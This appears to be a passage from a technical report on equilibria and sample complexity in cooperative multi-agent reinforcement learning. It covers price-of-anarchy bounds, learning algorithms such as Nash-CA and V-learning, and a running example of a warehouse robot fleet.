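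Covering problems, which Zhang and colleagues use as their test case, show where the constants come from. Suppose the team earns a point for every location that at least one robot covers, and that it now earns $v$ while the best plan would earn $v^*$. Consider each robot switching alone to its place in the best plan while the others stay where they are. Summed over all robots, these switches newly cover at least $v^* - v$ locations and uncover at most $v$, because a robot that leaves uncovers only the locations no other robot covers. The total gain is at least $v^* - 2v$, so the condition holds with $\lambda = \mu = 1$ and every equilibrium earns at least half the optimum.

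A Nash equilibrium can earn exactly half of the best team reward. Suppose the team earns one point for each location covered, robot 1 can cover X or Y, and robot 2 can cover X or stay at home. If robot 1 covers X and robot 2 stays at home, the team earns 1, and neither robot can raise that by changing only its own action. The best plan sends robot 1 to Y and robot 2 to X and earns 2.

For approximate equilibria, the bound of Zhang and colleagues loses a further $\varepsilon/(1+\mu)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the *sum* of all the players' possible gains. In this report, $\varepsilon$ limits each player's gain separately, so the extra loss can be as large as $n\varepsilon/(1+\mu)$. The partial-credit game shows that the factor of $n$ is necessary. It satisfies the condition with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, so its exact equilibria are optimal, but at $\varepsilon = 1/n$ the allowed loss $n\varepsilon$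 equals the whole value of the game.

A good price of anarchy at each time step, played as a separate game, doesn't guarantee a good one for the whole game. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two agents and three steps, in which each agent's choice between A and B at the first step determines its position in the other two. Each of the two later steps, played separately, has a price of anarchy of at least 1/2. Over the whole game, the team earns 2 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and 1 if they differ. If each chooses A with probability 3/4, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and the expected reward is 1.75, which is 7/16 of the optimal 4.

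Neither this theorem nor its covering example applies to the warehouse, where the priority zone affects every robot and the robots' positions affect the dispatcher. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) has a version for general Markov games, but it puts the smoothness condition on the value functions. Zhang and colleagues object that such a condition is hard to verify because value functions are usually hard to compute, which is a serious problem for a team as large as the warehouse fleet.

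In general, no efficient algorithm can steer towards the better equilibria unless P = NP. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that, in games with many players and a short description, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one. This remains true for approximate equilibria and for potential games. The proof starts from a game whose best outcome is hard to find and gives every player an extra action, opting out. Everyone opting out is a poor equilibrium, and any better equilibrium must put some probability on a good outcome of the original game.

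The players in that construction have different payoffs, but a simple argument covers teams. Let each agent set one variable of a logical formula, and let the team earn 1 if the formula is true. If the formula can be satisfied, the optimal payoff is 1. An algorithm that always returned an equilibrium worth at least half the optimum would then produce a satisfying assignment within a few random draws from that equilibrium, and so solve satisfiability, which is NP-hard.

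### When an equilibrium is optimal

An equilibrium is sure to be optimal if, at every suboptimal joint policy, some player can raise the reward by changing only its own policy. This holds when the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one player, as in the partial-credit game or a fleet with a fixed priority zone. It also holds when each player picks a number from a range, such as how much power to draw, and the common reward is a smooth concave function of all the numbers. At an equilibrium, no player can raise this reward by changing only its own number. Because the function is smooth, no small joint change can raise it to first order either, and because it is concave, such a point is a global maximum.

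If the reward is concave but not smooth, an equilibrium can still be suboptimal. For example, if two players choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and both receive the smaller of the two, $x=y=0$ is an equilibrium with a reward of 0. Letting players randomise among a few actions doesn't usually make every equilibrium optimal either, because the expected reward multiplies their probabilities together and such a product is not concave. The climbing game has a reward of this kind, and its equilibria have rewards of 11, 7 and 3.4.

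Another way to close the gap is to require a *strong* Nash equilibrium, which no group of players can improve on together. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) shows that in certain potential games the worst strong equilibrium is nearly as good as the best ordinary one. In a team, the group can include everyone, so a strong equilibrium is the optimum. Considering only smaller groups doesn't help much in the worst case. In the switch game with all 1,000 switches wrong, no group of 999 can gain anything.

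Anand and Karmarkar remark that an equilibrium may also be optimal in their setting under "certain global stability regularity assumptions", which they do not spell out there. The warehouse comes close to a counterexample. Suppose zone 4 had a better charging station, so that a robot there earned 20 instead of 10 while it had priority. If the dispatcher always requests zone 0 and all the robots gather there, the team earns $4 + 10 = 14$ per step, ignoring random slips in priority. If only the dispatcher switches to zone 4, or only the fleet moves there, the robots are one zone away from the priority zone and earn 1 each. If the dispatcher and fleet moved together, the team would earn 24 per step once it had settled there.

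### One robot or the whole fleet

In that example, all the robots changed their policies together. A Nash equilibrium is defined by what happens when only one robot changes its policy and the others keep theirs, which makes a great difference in a large fleet.

Suppose the dispatcher picks a new random set of $k$ robots to observe at each step, all rewards are non-negative, each robot's reward is at most $\bar r_l$, and the total reward in a step is at most $\bar r$. How much can the common value change if robot $i$ switches to any other policy while the dispatcher and the other robots keep theirs?

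We run the warehouse twice, once with the old policy for robot $i$ and once with the new one, and use the same random numbers in both runs for everything else, including which robots the dispatcher sees. Until robot $i$ first appears in a sample, the dispatcher sees the same zones in both runs, so it makes the same requests and the priority changes in the same way. The other robots see only their own zone and the priority, so they also move identically. Only robot $i$ differs, and its reward counts for $1/n$ of the average, so in these steps the rewards of the two runs differ by at most $\bar r_l/n$.

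Once the dispatcher has seen robot $i$, the runs may drift apart completely, and the rewards may differ by as much as $\bar r$. But this takes time. The chance that robot $i$ is in a given sample is $k/n$, so the chance that it has appeared by step $t$, counting from step 0, is at most $(t+1)k/n$. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$\Big|V^{(\tilde\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\frac{\bar r_l}{n} + \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\frac{(t+1)k}{n}\,\bar r \;=\; \frac{\bar r_l}{n(1-\gamma)} + \frac{k\,\bar r}{n(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

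The first term is the robot's own reward. The second is its influence through the dispatcher.

In the warehouse, $\bar r_l = 10.5$, $\bar r = 14.5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the bound is $(210 + 5800k)/n$. For 1,000 robots and $k = 10$, it is about 58, a fifth of the highest possible value, which is too loose to be very informative. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the team could lose all its later reward after a single observation of robot $i$. But it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so with 100,000 robots and the same $k$ it is 0.58, or 0.2 per cent of the highest value.

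In that larger warehouse, *every* robot policy satisfies the robots' part of the definition of a 0.6-approximate equilibrium, including one that keeps robots as far from the priority zone as possible. Only the dispatcher's part still constrains anything. Anand and Karmarkar's algorithm improves the dispatcher's policy and the robots' shared policy in turn. They prove that it reaches an approximate equilibrium whose error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, while one robot's influence shrinks like $k/n$. For fixed $k$ and a large enough fleet, their guarantee therefore does not constrain the robots' policies if it covers only individual deviations.

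The informative test is the *shared* deviation, in which all the robots switch to the same new policy together:

$$\max_{\tilde\pi_l}\, V^{(\pi_g,\tilde\pi_l)}(s) - V^{(\pi_g,\pi_l)}(s) \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

In a simplified warehouse, the priority always stays at zone 2, and each of 1,000 robots picks one zone permanently. If all of them pick zone 0, each earns 0.67 per step instead of the 10 it would earn in zone 2. Moving one robot to zone 2 raises the team's value by 0.19, while moving all of them raises it by 187. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, all robots choosing zone 0 is therefore an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, even though they could gain more than 900 times $\varepsilon$ by moving together.

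Anand and Karmarkar use both notions. Their definition of a Nash equilibrium has one inequality for the dispatcher and one for each robot. But the gap in their convergence proof compares the current robot policy with the best policy the *whole fleet* could adopt, and their algorithm also updates the fleet as a block. They connect the two by observing that when all robots share one policy, the $n$ robot inequalities are identical, so the game reduces to one between the dispatcher and a representative robot. Each inequality, however, still covers a policy change by only one of the $n$ robots. The guarantee is more useful when read in the shared sense, as an equilibrium between two players, the dispatcher and the fleet.

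A policy that no shared change can improve may still be improved by one player changing alone. Two taxis earn 1 if both go home and 1 if both work, so switching together between these fixed choices doesn't help, but if only one switches, the reward rises to 2. Emmons and colleagues prove that allowing randomised policies removes this problem in one-shot games with a common payoff and interchangeable players. In these games, any shared randomised policy that small shared changes cannot improve is an exact Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by switching to some action, every player could shift a small probability $p$ to that action. The chance that exactly one player's choice changes would be roughly proportional to $p$, and the chance that two or more change would be roughly proportional to $p^2$. For small enough $p$, the gain from single changes would outweigh any loss from multiple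 changes, so the shared policy could not have been a local optimum.

A Nash equilibrium need not be optimal for the team. If both passenger groups are large and need both taxis, so that the team earns 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise, it is an equilibrium for each taxi to choose its destination by a separate fair coin toss, because neither can do better by changing its policy alone. The team then earns 0.5 on average, but it would earn 1 if both taxis switched to "always go home".

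Sharing a policy can lower the team's best achievable reward. Two identical taxis can achieve 2 with different policies, but at most 1.5 with a shared one. Anand and Karmarkar assume a shared robot policy "without loss" because the robots are identical. The taxi example shows that identical agents alone don't justify this assumption, although the warehouse doesn't reward splitting up as the taxi example does.

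### The case for aiming at an equilibrium

Many papers still aim for an equilibrium, and the most practical reason is that it can be checked one player at a time. In a one-shot game with 20 agents, two actions each and no noise, 21 trials show whether a given combination of actions is an equilibrium, one for the combination itself and one for each agent's switch to its other action. Showing that the combination is optimal, with no further knowledge of the game, requires trying all 1,048,576 combinations. In a Markov game, a player whose teammates keep their policies fixed faces an ordinary MDP, so an equilibrium check consists of $n$ single-agent problems. This avoids a search over joint actions, though each problem can still have an enormous number of joint states.

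Nash equilibria are also exactly the points where gradient play can stop, provided every policy visits every state with positive probability. Zhang, Ren and Li (2022) prove this in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, where each agent adjusts its own action probabilities in the direction that raises its value. With a single agent, all such points are optimal. They also prove that, in teams, equilibria are stable if any change by a single agent strictly lowers the value, and unstable if every agent mixes all its actions. This suggests that the worst equilibrium is not always the one where learning gets stuck. In the climbing game, the mixed equilibrium worth 3.4 is unstable, since the reward rises if both agents shift slightly towards action 1, whereas the equilibrium worth 7 is stable.

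Because everyone in a team shares one value function, a change that helps the player who makes it also helps the team, which is not guaranteed when players' interests conflict. If the fleet starts from an existing dispatch rule and accepts only such improvements, it ends at an equilibrium at least as good as that rule. The number of steps this takes depends on the algorithm. In a deployed system, an equilibrium also means that retraining any one unit alone cannot improve the team's performance.

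Anand and Karmarkar argue that one must settle for a locally optimal policy, by which they mean a Nash equilibrium, because nobody in the warehouse can carry out the unrestricted optimum. That policy would in general depend on the zones of all the robots, and the dispatcher sees only $k$ of them. This is true, but it shows only that the target has to lie within the policy classes that the agents can carry out. Those classes still contain a best pair $(\pi_g, \pi_l)$, and an equilibrium can fall short of it, just as the equilibrium worth 7 falls short of 11. The reason to settle for an equilibrium is that the best pair is hard to find, and limited information tends to make it harder.

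## Finding an approximate equilibrium without trying every joint action

Finding an approximate equilibrium of a team game can take few samples even when finding the team optimum takes exponentially many. Many bounds for Markov games build on the short argument that shows this.

### Counting switches

Suppose $n$ agents play a team game with a single step and no state, like the switch game. Agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions, and the common reward $u(a)$ of a joint action $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The search can start from any joint action. The agents take turns trying their other actions while everyone else's actions stay fixed, and an agent switches if it finds an action that raises the reward by more than $\varepsilon$. After a switch, the agents start testing again from the new joint action. The search ends when no agent finds such an improvement in a full pass.

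At that point no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its action alone, so the joint action is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. (Randomising doesn't help a deviator, since a mixture of actions earns no more than the best action in it.) The search has to end because the agents share one reward. Every switch raises $u$ by more than $\varepsilon$, and $u$ cannot rise above 1, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ switches. One pass tests $\sum_i (A_i-1)$ alternatives, so the whole search needs at most

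$$1 + \lceil 1/\varepsilon\rceil \sum_{i=1}^n (A_i-1)$$

evaluations, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 20 agents, two actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at most 9 switches, 10 passes of 20 tests and 201 evaluations. Trying every joint action would take 1,048,576.

The limit on the number of switches does not depend on $n$, which makes the result weaker than it looks. With 1,000 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at most 99 switches happen, so at least 901 agents keep their starting action. In the partial-credit game, one agent can change the reward by only $1/n$, so $\varepsilon$ has to be slightly below $1/n$ for the search to do anything useful. The search then makes at most about $n$ switches and needs about $n^2$ evaluations. For 1,000 agents, that is a million evaluations, far fewer than the $10^{301}$ joint actions. The search also stops at the first equilibrium it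 reaches, even if it is a bad one, as the Q-learners did in the climbing game.

### Noisy rewards

If each evaluation returns a random reward with mean $u(a)$, the agents have to average repeated trials. They can estimate every value to within $\varepsilon/6$ and switch only if the estimated gain exceeds $2\varepsilon/3$. Each estimated gain is then off by at most $\varepsilon/3$, so every switch raises the true reward by more than $\varepsilon/3$. The search therefore makes fewer than $3/\varepsilon$ switches, and when it ends, no switch would raise the true reward by more than $\varepsilon$.

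By Hoeffding's inequality, each estimate takes about $18/\varepsilon^2$ trials times a logarithm. The total is of the order of

$$\frac{A_1 + \dots + A_n}{\varepsilon^3},$$

up to logarithms. Two of the three factors of $1/\varepsilon$ pay for the averaging and one for the number of switches. In the example with 20 agents, the search makes at most 30 passes and estimates 21 values in each. For a failure probability of 5 per cent, every estimate needs about 18,200 trials, and the total is 11.5 million. Estimating all the joint actions well enough to pick one within 0.1 of the best would take about 3.7 billion.

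The factor $A_1 + \dots + A_n$ is unavoidable if the equilibrium has to be deterministic. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games...?* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) proves this with a construction from coding theory. For seven agents with two actions each, a Hamming code selects 16 of the 128 joint actions so that each of the other 112 differs from one of the 16 in exactly one agent's action. The team wins with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ if it plays one of the 16 and with probability $1/2$ otherwise. From any other joint action, some agent can gain $\varepsilon$ by switching, so the 16 are the only deterministic equilibria.

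With $n$ agents, a similar construction makes at most a fraction $2/n$ of the joint actions good. A learner has to test on the order of $n$ joint actions to find a good one, and it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials to recognise one despite the noise. The lower bound is therefore on the order of $(A_1+\dots+A_n)/\varepsilon^2$. This is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, and Song and colleagues left that gap open.

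### One agent at a time in a Markov game

In a Markov game, an agent switches to a new policy instead of a new action. It cannot test all its policies, but it doesn't have to. While the other agents keep their policies, agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP whose transitions average over what the others do:

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The sum has exponentially many terms, one for each joint action of the other agents. No agent has to compute it, because the other agents sample a joint action whenever they act. Each step the team takes in the environment therefore gives agent $i$ one sample from its averaged MDP.

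Song and colleagues build this into an algorithm called Nash-CA (for coordinate ascent). Each episode starts from a fixed state and lasts $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. In each round, the team first plays its current joint policy for about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to measure its value. Each agent in turn then runs a single-agent learning algorithm while the others keep their policies fixed, and the team measures the value of the agent's learned policy. If the largest measured gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the agent that achieved it adopts its new policy and a new round begins. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

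The errors add up as they did with noisy rewards. Each learned policy is within $\varepsilon/4$ of the best response, and each measured value is within $\varepsilon/8$ of the truth. Each adopted policy therefore raises the team's value by at least $\varepsilon/4$. Since that value lies between 0 and $H$, there are at most $4H/\varepsilon$ rounds. When the algorithm stops, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/4 + \varepsilon/4 = \varepsilon$.

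Learning one best response takes on the order of $H^3 S A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for small $\varepsilon$, where $S$ is the number of joint states. For a team, the total is

$$\frac{H^4\, S\,(A_1+\dots+A_n)}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes, up to logarithms. The same proof covers Markov potential games, in which the players' rewards may differ but one function, the potential, rises by exactly a player's gain whenever that player alone changes policy. The potential can be as large as $nH$ instead of $H$, which costs another factor of $n$.

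The best earlier method that Song and colleagues cite for general Markov games needs $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Comparing the exponents, they conclude that Nash-CA needs fewer episodes unless $\varepsilon$ is below $\sum_i A_i/\prod_i A_i$. For 20 agents with two actions each, that threshold is about 0.00004.

Their bound has a second term, proportional to $S^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is larger than the main one unless $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $1/S$, so it would dominate in a warehouse with more than a few robots. The term comes from the single-agent algorithm, which has to explore live. Zurek and Chen's simulator bound has no such term. A learner with a simulator imitates its teammates by drawing their actions from their policies and submitting the joint action to the simulator. If every agent sees the joint state, replacing the live bound with the simulator bound gives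 $S\sum_i A_i/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^3)$ samples.

The table below applies this formula to the small warehouses from earlier, again with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and without constants or logarithms. The times assume a billion samples per second.

| Robots | Joint actions | Sum of action counts | Team optimum, central learner | Equilibrium, one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
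| 2 | 45 | 11 | $1.1\times10^{9}$ samples (1 second) | $2.8\times10^{10}$ samples (28 seconds) |
| 10 | $3.0\times10^{5}$ | 35 | $2.9\times10^{18}$ samples (91 years) | $3.4\times10^{16}$ samples (1 year) |
| 20 | $1.7\times10^{10}$ | 65 | $1.7\times10^{30}$ samples (53 trillion years) | $6.2\times10^{23}$ samples (20 million years) |

With two robots, the central learner needs fewer samples and also finds a better answer. With about ten or more, the one-at-a-time search needs far fewer samples than the central learner, but still too many to be practical because there are so many joint states.

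### Learning at the same time

Nash-CA requires coordination. Only one agent can learn at a time, while the others keep their policies fixed, and somebody has to compare the gains and announce who may switch. If the two taxis from the previous section are heading for the same group of passengers, each has reason to switch to the other group. Without turns, both can switch at once, end up together again, and have the same reason to switch back.

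Agents that learn simultaneously need another way to avoid this trap. *Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Mao et al., 2021) divides learning into stages, so that each agent's environment stays almost stationary for a while. Each agent observes only the state and its own actions, and need not know that it has teammates. The agents reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium of a team game within about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes. This is a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ more than Nash-CA needs, but the agents don't have to take turns or make announcements.

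In the gradient play of Zhang and colleagues, all agents update their policies at the same time, in small steps. Between updates, the agents play their current policies for a long stretch, and each estimates its averaged MDP from its record of states, its own actions and rewards. It uses this estimate to choose its next step. Each agent also keeps a small minimum probability on every action, because it gets no data on actions it never tries.

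This method finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of a Markov potential game with about $n/\varepsilon^6$ samples, times a polynomial in the other quantities. The number of policy updates grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and each update needs a stretch of play whose length grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Zhang and colleagues describe the dependence on $n$ as linear, but multiplying the two conditions in their theorem gives $n$ times the sum of the action counts, which is quadratic in $n$ and still far from exponential.

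They attribute the high exponent partly to old data becoming outdated. A single learner can reuse every transition it has seen because its environment stays the same. In a team, an agent's transition probabilities, averaged over its teammates' actions, change whenever a teammate changes policy, so every update requires new play.

The theorem also assumes that, whatever policies the agents follow, the team has probability at least $\sigma$ of being in each state after some fixed time. These probabilities sum to 1 over the states, so $\sigma$ is at most $1/S$, and the sample bound grows at least as $S^6$. For the two-robot warehouse, which has 125 joint states, $S^6$ alone is about $4\times10^{12}$.

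Nash-CA cut the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ from 6 to 3. It also does not need this assumption, because its single-agent learner explores deliberately. Later work on simultaneous learning has reduced the exponent more slowly. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses another gradient method, which needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates when the gradients are exact, with no explicit dependence on the number of states. With sampled data and value functions that are linear in known features, the method needs about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples.

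*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) obtains sample bounds of $1/\varepsilon^4$ with a simulator and $1/\varepsilon^5$ from live play. It presents the first as an improvement on the $1/\varepsilon^6$ of Zhang and colleagues, but gradient play collects its own trajectories, so the fairer comparison is between $1/\varepsilon^6$ and $1/\varepsilon^5$. The simulator bound also omits a factor of $S\sum_i A_i$, which arises because the learner draws a batch of trajectories for every state and every action of every agent.

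Neither figure matches the $1/\varepsilon^3$ of Nash-CA. The main advance of Barakat and colleagues is to cover games whose objective need not be a sum of rewards over time. For example, a team of patrol robots can aim to spread its visits over an area according to a target distribution.

### The cheaper goal of a coarse correlated equilibrium

The smallest sample bounds are for coarse correlated equilibria, and these bounds don't require a common reward. Suppose every player of a one-step game repeatedly picks an action, sees its own reward and shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Good algorithms of this kind, called no-regret algorithms, guarantee that after $T$ rounds player $i$'s average reward is at most about $\sqrt{A_i/T}$ below what its best single action would have earned against the same play by the others. After about $A_i/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, this shortfall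 is below $\varepsilon$.

A mediator can pick one of the past rounds at random and have everyone act as they did in that round. A player that opts out in advance has to commit to a single action, which would have earned at most $\varepsilon$ more on average over the past rounds. The resulting distribution over joint actions is therefore an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. All the players learn from the same rounds, so the number of rounds depends on the largest number of actions any player has, not on the sum over players. For 20 agents with two actions each and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give 200 rounds, compared with 40,000 for an approximate Nash equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms.

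*V-Learning* (2021) extends this idea to Markov games. Each player keeps an estimate of the value $V$ of every state together with its own action probabilities there, and runs a no-regret algorithm separately in each state. Nobody stores a Q-function over joint actions. Song and colleagues independently analysed a closely related algorithm and proved a bound of

$$\frac{H^5\, S\,\max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

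episodes. To carry out the result, the players have to share a random number. It tells them which past episode to imitate, and at each step they use it again to choose an earlier visit to the current state and act as they did then. The output is thus a recording of the whole learning process, which the players have to keep.

The simulator bound of Li and colleagues, quoted earlier, is $H^4S\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ single transitions. The live bound above, converted to transitions, is $H^6 S\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$. The simulator bound is smaller by a factor of $H^2$ but uses the sum of the action counts instead of the maximum. In a warehouse with 1,000 robots and $H=20$, $H^2$ is 400 and the sum is 601 times the maximum, so the simulator bound is only about 1.5 times the live bound.

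*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies games in which a player's immediate reward depends on its own action and on an aggregate of everyone else's. In an electricity market, for instance, a household's costs depend on its own use and on total demand. A household that can observe total demand can work out what each of its possible actions would have cost, not just the one it took. When the aggregate is predictable, this tightens the error bounds at each stage of learning. The overall worst-case bound still has the same order as the live bound above.

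The table below lists the bounds without logarithmic factors. An episode has $H$ steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor in games that go on indefinitely.

| Source | Goal | Data | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Nash-CA | Nash equilibrium of a team | live play, one agent learning at a time | $H^4S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^3$ episodes (small $\varepsilon$) |
| Mao and colleagues | Nash equilibrium of a team | live play, all learning at once | $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes |
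| Zhang and colleagues, gradient play | Nash equilibrium of a potential game | live play that reaches every state | $n/\varepsilon^6$ steps, times a polynomial in $S$, $\max_i A_i$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Ding and colleagues | Nash equilibrium of a potential game | sampled play, known features | $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples |
| Barakat and colleagues | Nash equilibrium, more general objectives | simulator | $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples |
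| Barakat and colleagues | Nash equilibrium, more general objectives | live play | $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples |
| Song and colleagues, V-learning | coarse correlated equilibrium, any rewards | live play, all learning at once | $H^5S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Li and colleagues | coarse correlated equilibrium, any rewards | simulator | $H^4S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ transitions |
| Mu and colleagues | coarse correlated equilibrium, aggregate rewards | live play plus the aggregate | $H^5S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |

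A method with a lower exponent isn't necessarily better for a team, because a coarse correlated equilibrium can have a lower value than the worst Nash equilibrium, as in the climbing game.

### Players with different rewards

The switching argument fails when one player's gain can be another's loss. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser gains by switching, so the switching never ends. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

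Song and colleagues restate a result by Rubinstein (2016) for one-step games with noise-free rewards in which each of $n$ players has two actions. At some fixed accuracy $\varepsilon_0$, independent of $n$, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes a number of evaluations exponential in $n$. Their version covers only algorithms whose failure probability $\delta$ is exponentially small. Since lowering $\delta$ normally adds just a factor of $\log(1/\delta)$ to the number of evaluations, the result rules out any method that is polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

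### Exact equilibria

The search also depends on the slack $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, only the number of joint actions limits the number of switches. If every agent has two actions, the joint actions are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and a single agent's switch moves the team along an edge. A deterministic exact equilibrium is then a local maximum, meaning a corner with no better neighbour. Every team game has one, since the optimal joint action is a local maximum, but finding one can take exponentially many evaluations.

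David Aldous proved this in *Minimization Algorithms and Random Walk on the d-Cube* (1983). In the proof, a random walk starts at a secret corner and moves along a random edge at each step until it has visited every corner. The earlier the walk first reaches a corner, the higher that corner's reward. Every corner except the start has a neighbour with a higher reward, the one from which the walk first arrived, so the start is the only equilibrium.

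A learner can look for it by trying corners at random, hoping to find one that the walk reached early, or by tracing the walk backwards from a corner it already knows. About $q$ random trials find a corner that the walk reached around step $2^n/q$, and tracing back from there takes about $2^n/q$ evaluations. The total is smallest near $q = 2^{n/2}$, and Aldous showed that no algorithm can do much better. Scott Aaronson and Shengyu Zhang later sharpened the bound, and Zhang's version, of the order of $\sqrt{n}\,2^{n/2}$, is exact up to a constant factor. That is about 4,600 evaluations for 20 agents and $10^{152}$ for 1,000.

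This is consistent with the 201 evaluations that suffice for an approximate equilibrium. If the rewards in Aldous's game lie between 0 and 1, each step back along the walk improves the reward by only about $2^{-n}$, so an agent that switches only for gains above $\varepsilon$ ignores such steps.

### Learning rules that take too long

Some natural learning rules are slow even in games where a more careful search would be fast. One such rule is round-robin best response, in which the agents take turns and each switches to its best action, however small the gain.

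A path through the cube shows how slow this can be. Four agents start switched off, and the team's reward rises by 1/6 with each step of the following sequence: agent 1 on, agent 2 on, agent 3 on, agent 4 on, agent 2 off, agent 1 off. Every joint action outside this sequence earns 0. Only the next agent in the sequence can gain at each point, so the team must go through all six steps to reach the equilibrium at the end.

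Adding two agents more than doubles the length of such a path. The existing agents follow the old path to its end while both new agents are off. The new agents then switch on one after the other, and the existing agents follow the old path backwards. A path of $L$ steps becomes one of $2L+2$ steps. It has no shortcuts, because joint actions that aren't consecutive on it are always more than one switch apart. The path has 2,046 steps with 20 agents and about $6\times10^{150}$ with 1,000 agents. But with 20 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the starting point already counts as an approximate equilibrium, although it earns 0 and the end of the path earns 1.

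In *fictitious play*, each agent chooses the best reply to the frequencies with which the others have played their actions so far. It converges to an equilibrium in every potential game, but Panageas and colleagues showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) that it can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of *actions*. Their example has only two players with identical rewards and a single equilibrium. Convergence can be this slow because, after $t$ rounds, one more round changes the frequencies by only about $1/t$, so an agent can need more rounds to switch actions than have been played so far.

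The switching search cannot get stuck this way in the same game. With two players, 50 actions each, and rewards between 0 and 1, it would need at most 981 evaluations to reach an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The exponential time is therefore due to fictitious play rather than the game.

### The joint states remain

None of the methods in this section removes the dependence on the joint states. In the full warehouse, Nash-CA would need more than $10^{699}$ episodes even if every factor in its bound except $S$ were 1.

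A bound that does not contain $S$ explicitly can contain another quantity in its place. Ding and colleagues measure the difficulty of exploration with a coefficient that compares the states the team visits under different policies with a reference distribution. For the best reference distribution, this coefficient equals the sum, over all states, of the largest share of discounted time that any joint policy can spend there. It lies between 1 and $S$, and it is close to $S$ if the team can keep itself in almost any state it chooses. Barakat and colleagues use a similar coefficient, and their general upper bound on it is at least $S/(1-\gamma)$.

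Settling for an equilibrium instead of the optimum does not reduce the number of samples needed to handle many joint states. In the earlier example with $n$ lamps and one operator, an exact equilibrium is the optimum because there is only one player. If the lamp pattern is drawn at random, an operator that knows the right button for a fraction $q$ of the patterns and guesses for the rest earns $0.5 + q/2$ on average. Getting within 0.4 of the optimum therefore requires learning a fifth of all patterns, which takes about 210,000 queries for 20 lamps and more than $10^{300}$ for 1,000. Avoiding this requires assumptions about how the joint state is built up from the states of individual agents.

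## Large joint state spaces: separate features and local interaction

The lamp example shows that no method can handle exponentially many joint states in every game, so a method must exploit some structure in the particular game. When agents differ from one another, theorists have mostly assumed either that each agent's values depend on the joint state only through a modest number of known features, or that agents directly affect only their neighbours in a network, so distant agents have little effect on each other.

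### Features for each agent

A single agent whose transitions are linear in known features can learn from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states. Extending this to a team by treating the joint action as a single action, with features of the form $\phi(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, brings back exponential dependence on the number of agents, as Cui, Zhang and Du (2023) explain in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*. If any joint action in any state may have any value, the learner needs one feature for each combination, or $S\prod_i A_i$ features in total, and the sample bounds grow with that number. A game with one state and 20 agents with two actions each would need 1,048,576 features.

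Cui and colleagues, and independently Wang and colleagues, gave each agent its own features instead. Agent $i$ has a known map $\phi_i(s,a_i)$, which describes the state and the agent's *own* action with $d$ numbers. The assumption, called independent linear function approximation, is that agent $i$ has a linear Q-function whenever the others keep their policies $\pi_{-i}$ fixed:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i) = \phi_i(s,a_i)^\top \theta_i(\pi).$$

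The features never change, but the weights $\theta_i$ depend on what all the agents are currently doing. In the game with 20 agents, each agent needs two features, one per action, and its two weights are the average rewards of those actions given its teammates' current behaviour. When a teammate changes its behaviour, the agent has to estimate its weights again. It never learns the value of any joint action, so it cannot recognise the team optimum, but it can tell whether it would gain by switching alone.

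The theorems assume that the Q-functions are linear in the features, and that the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state is also linear in them, for any value function the learner might estimate along the way.

### Learning with separate features

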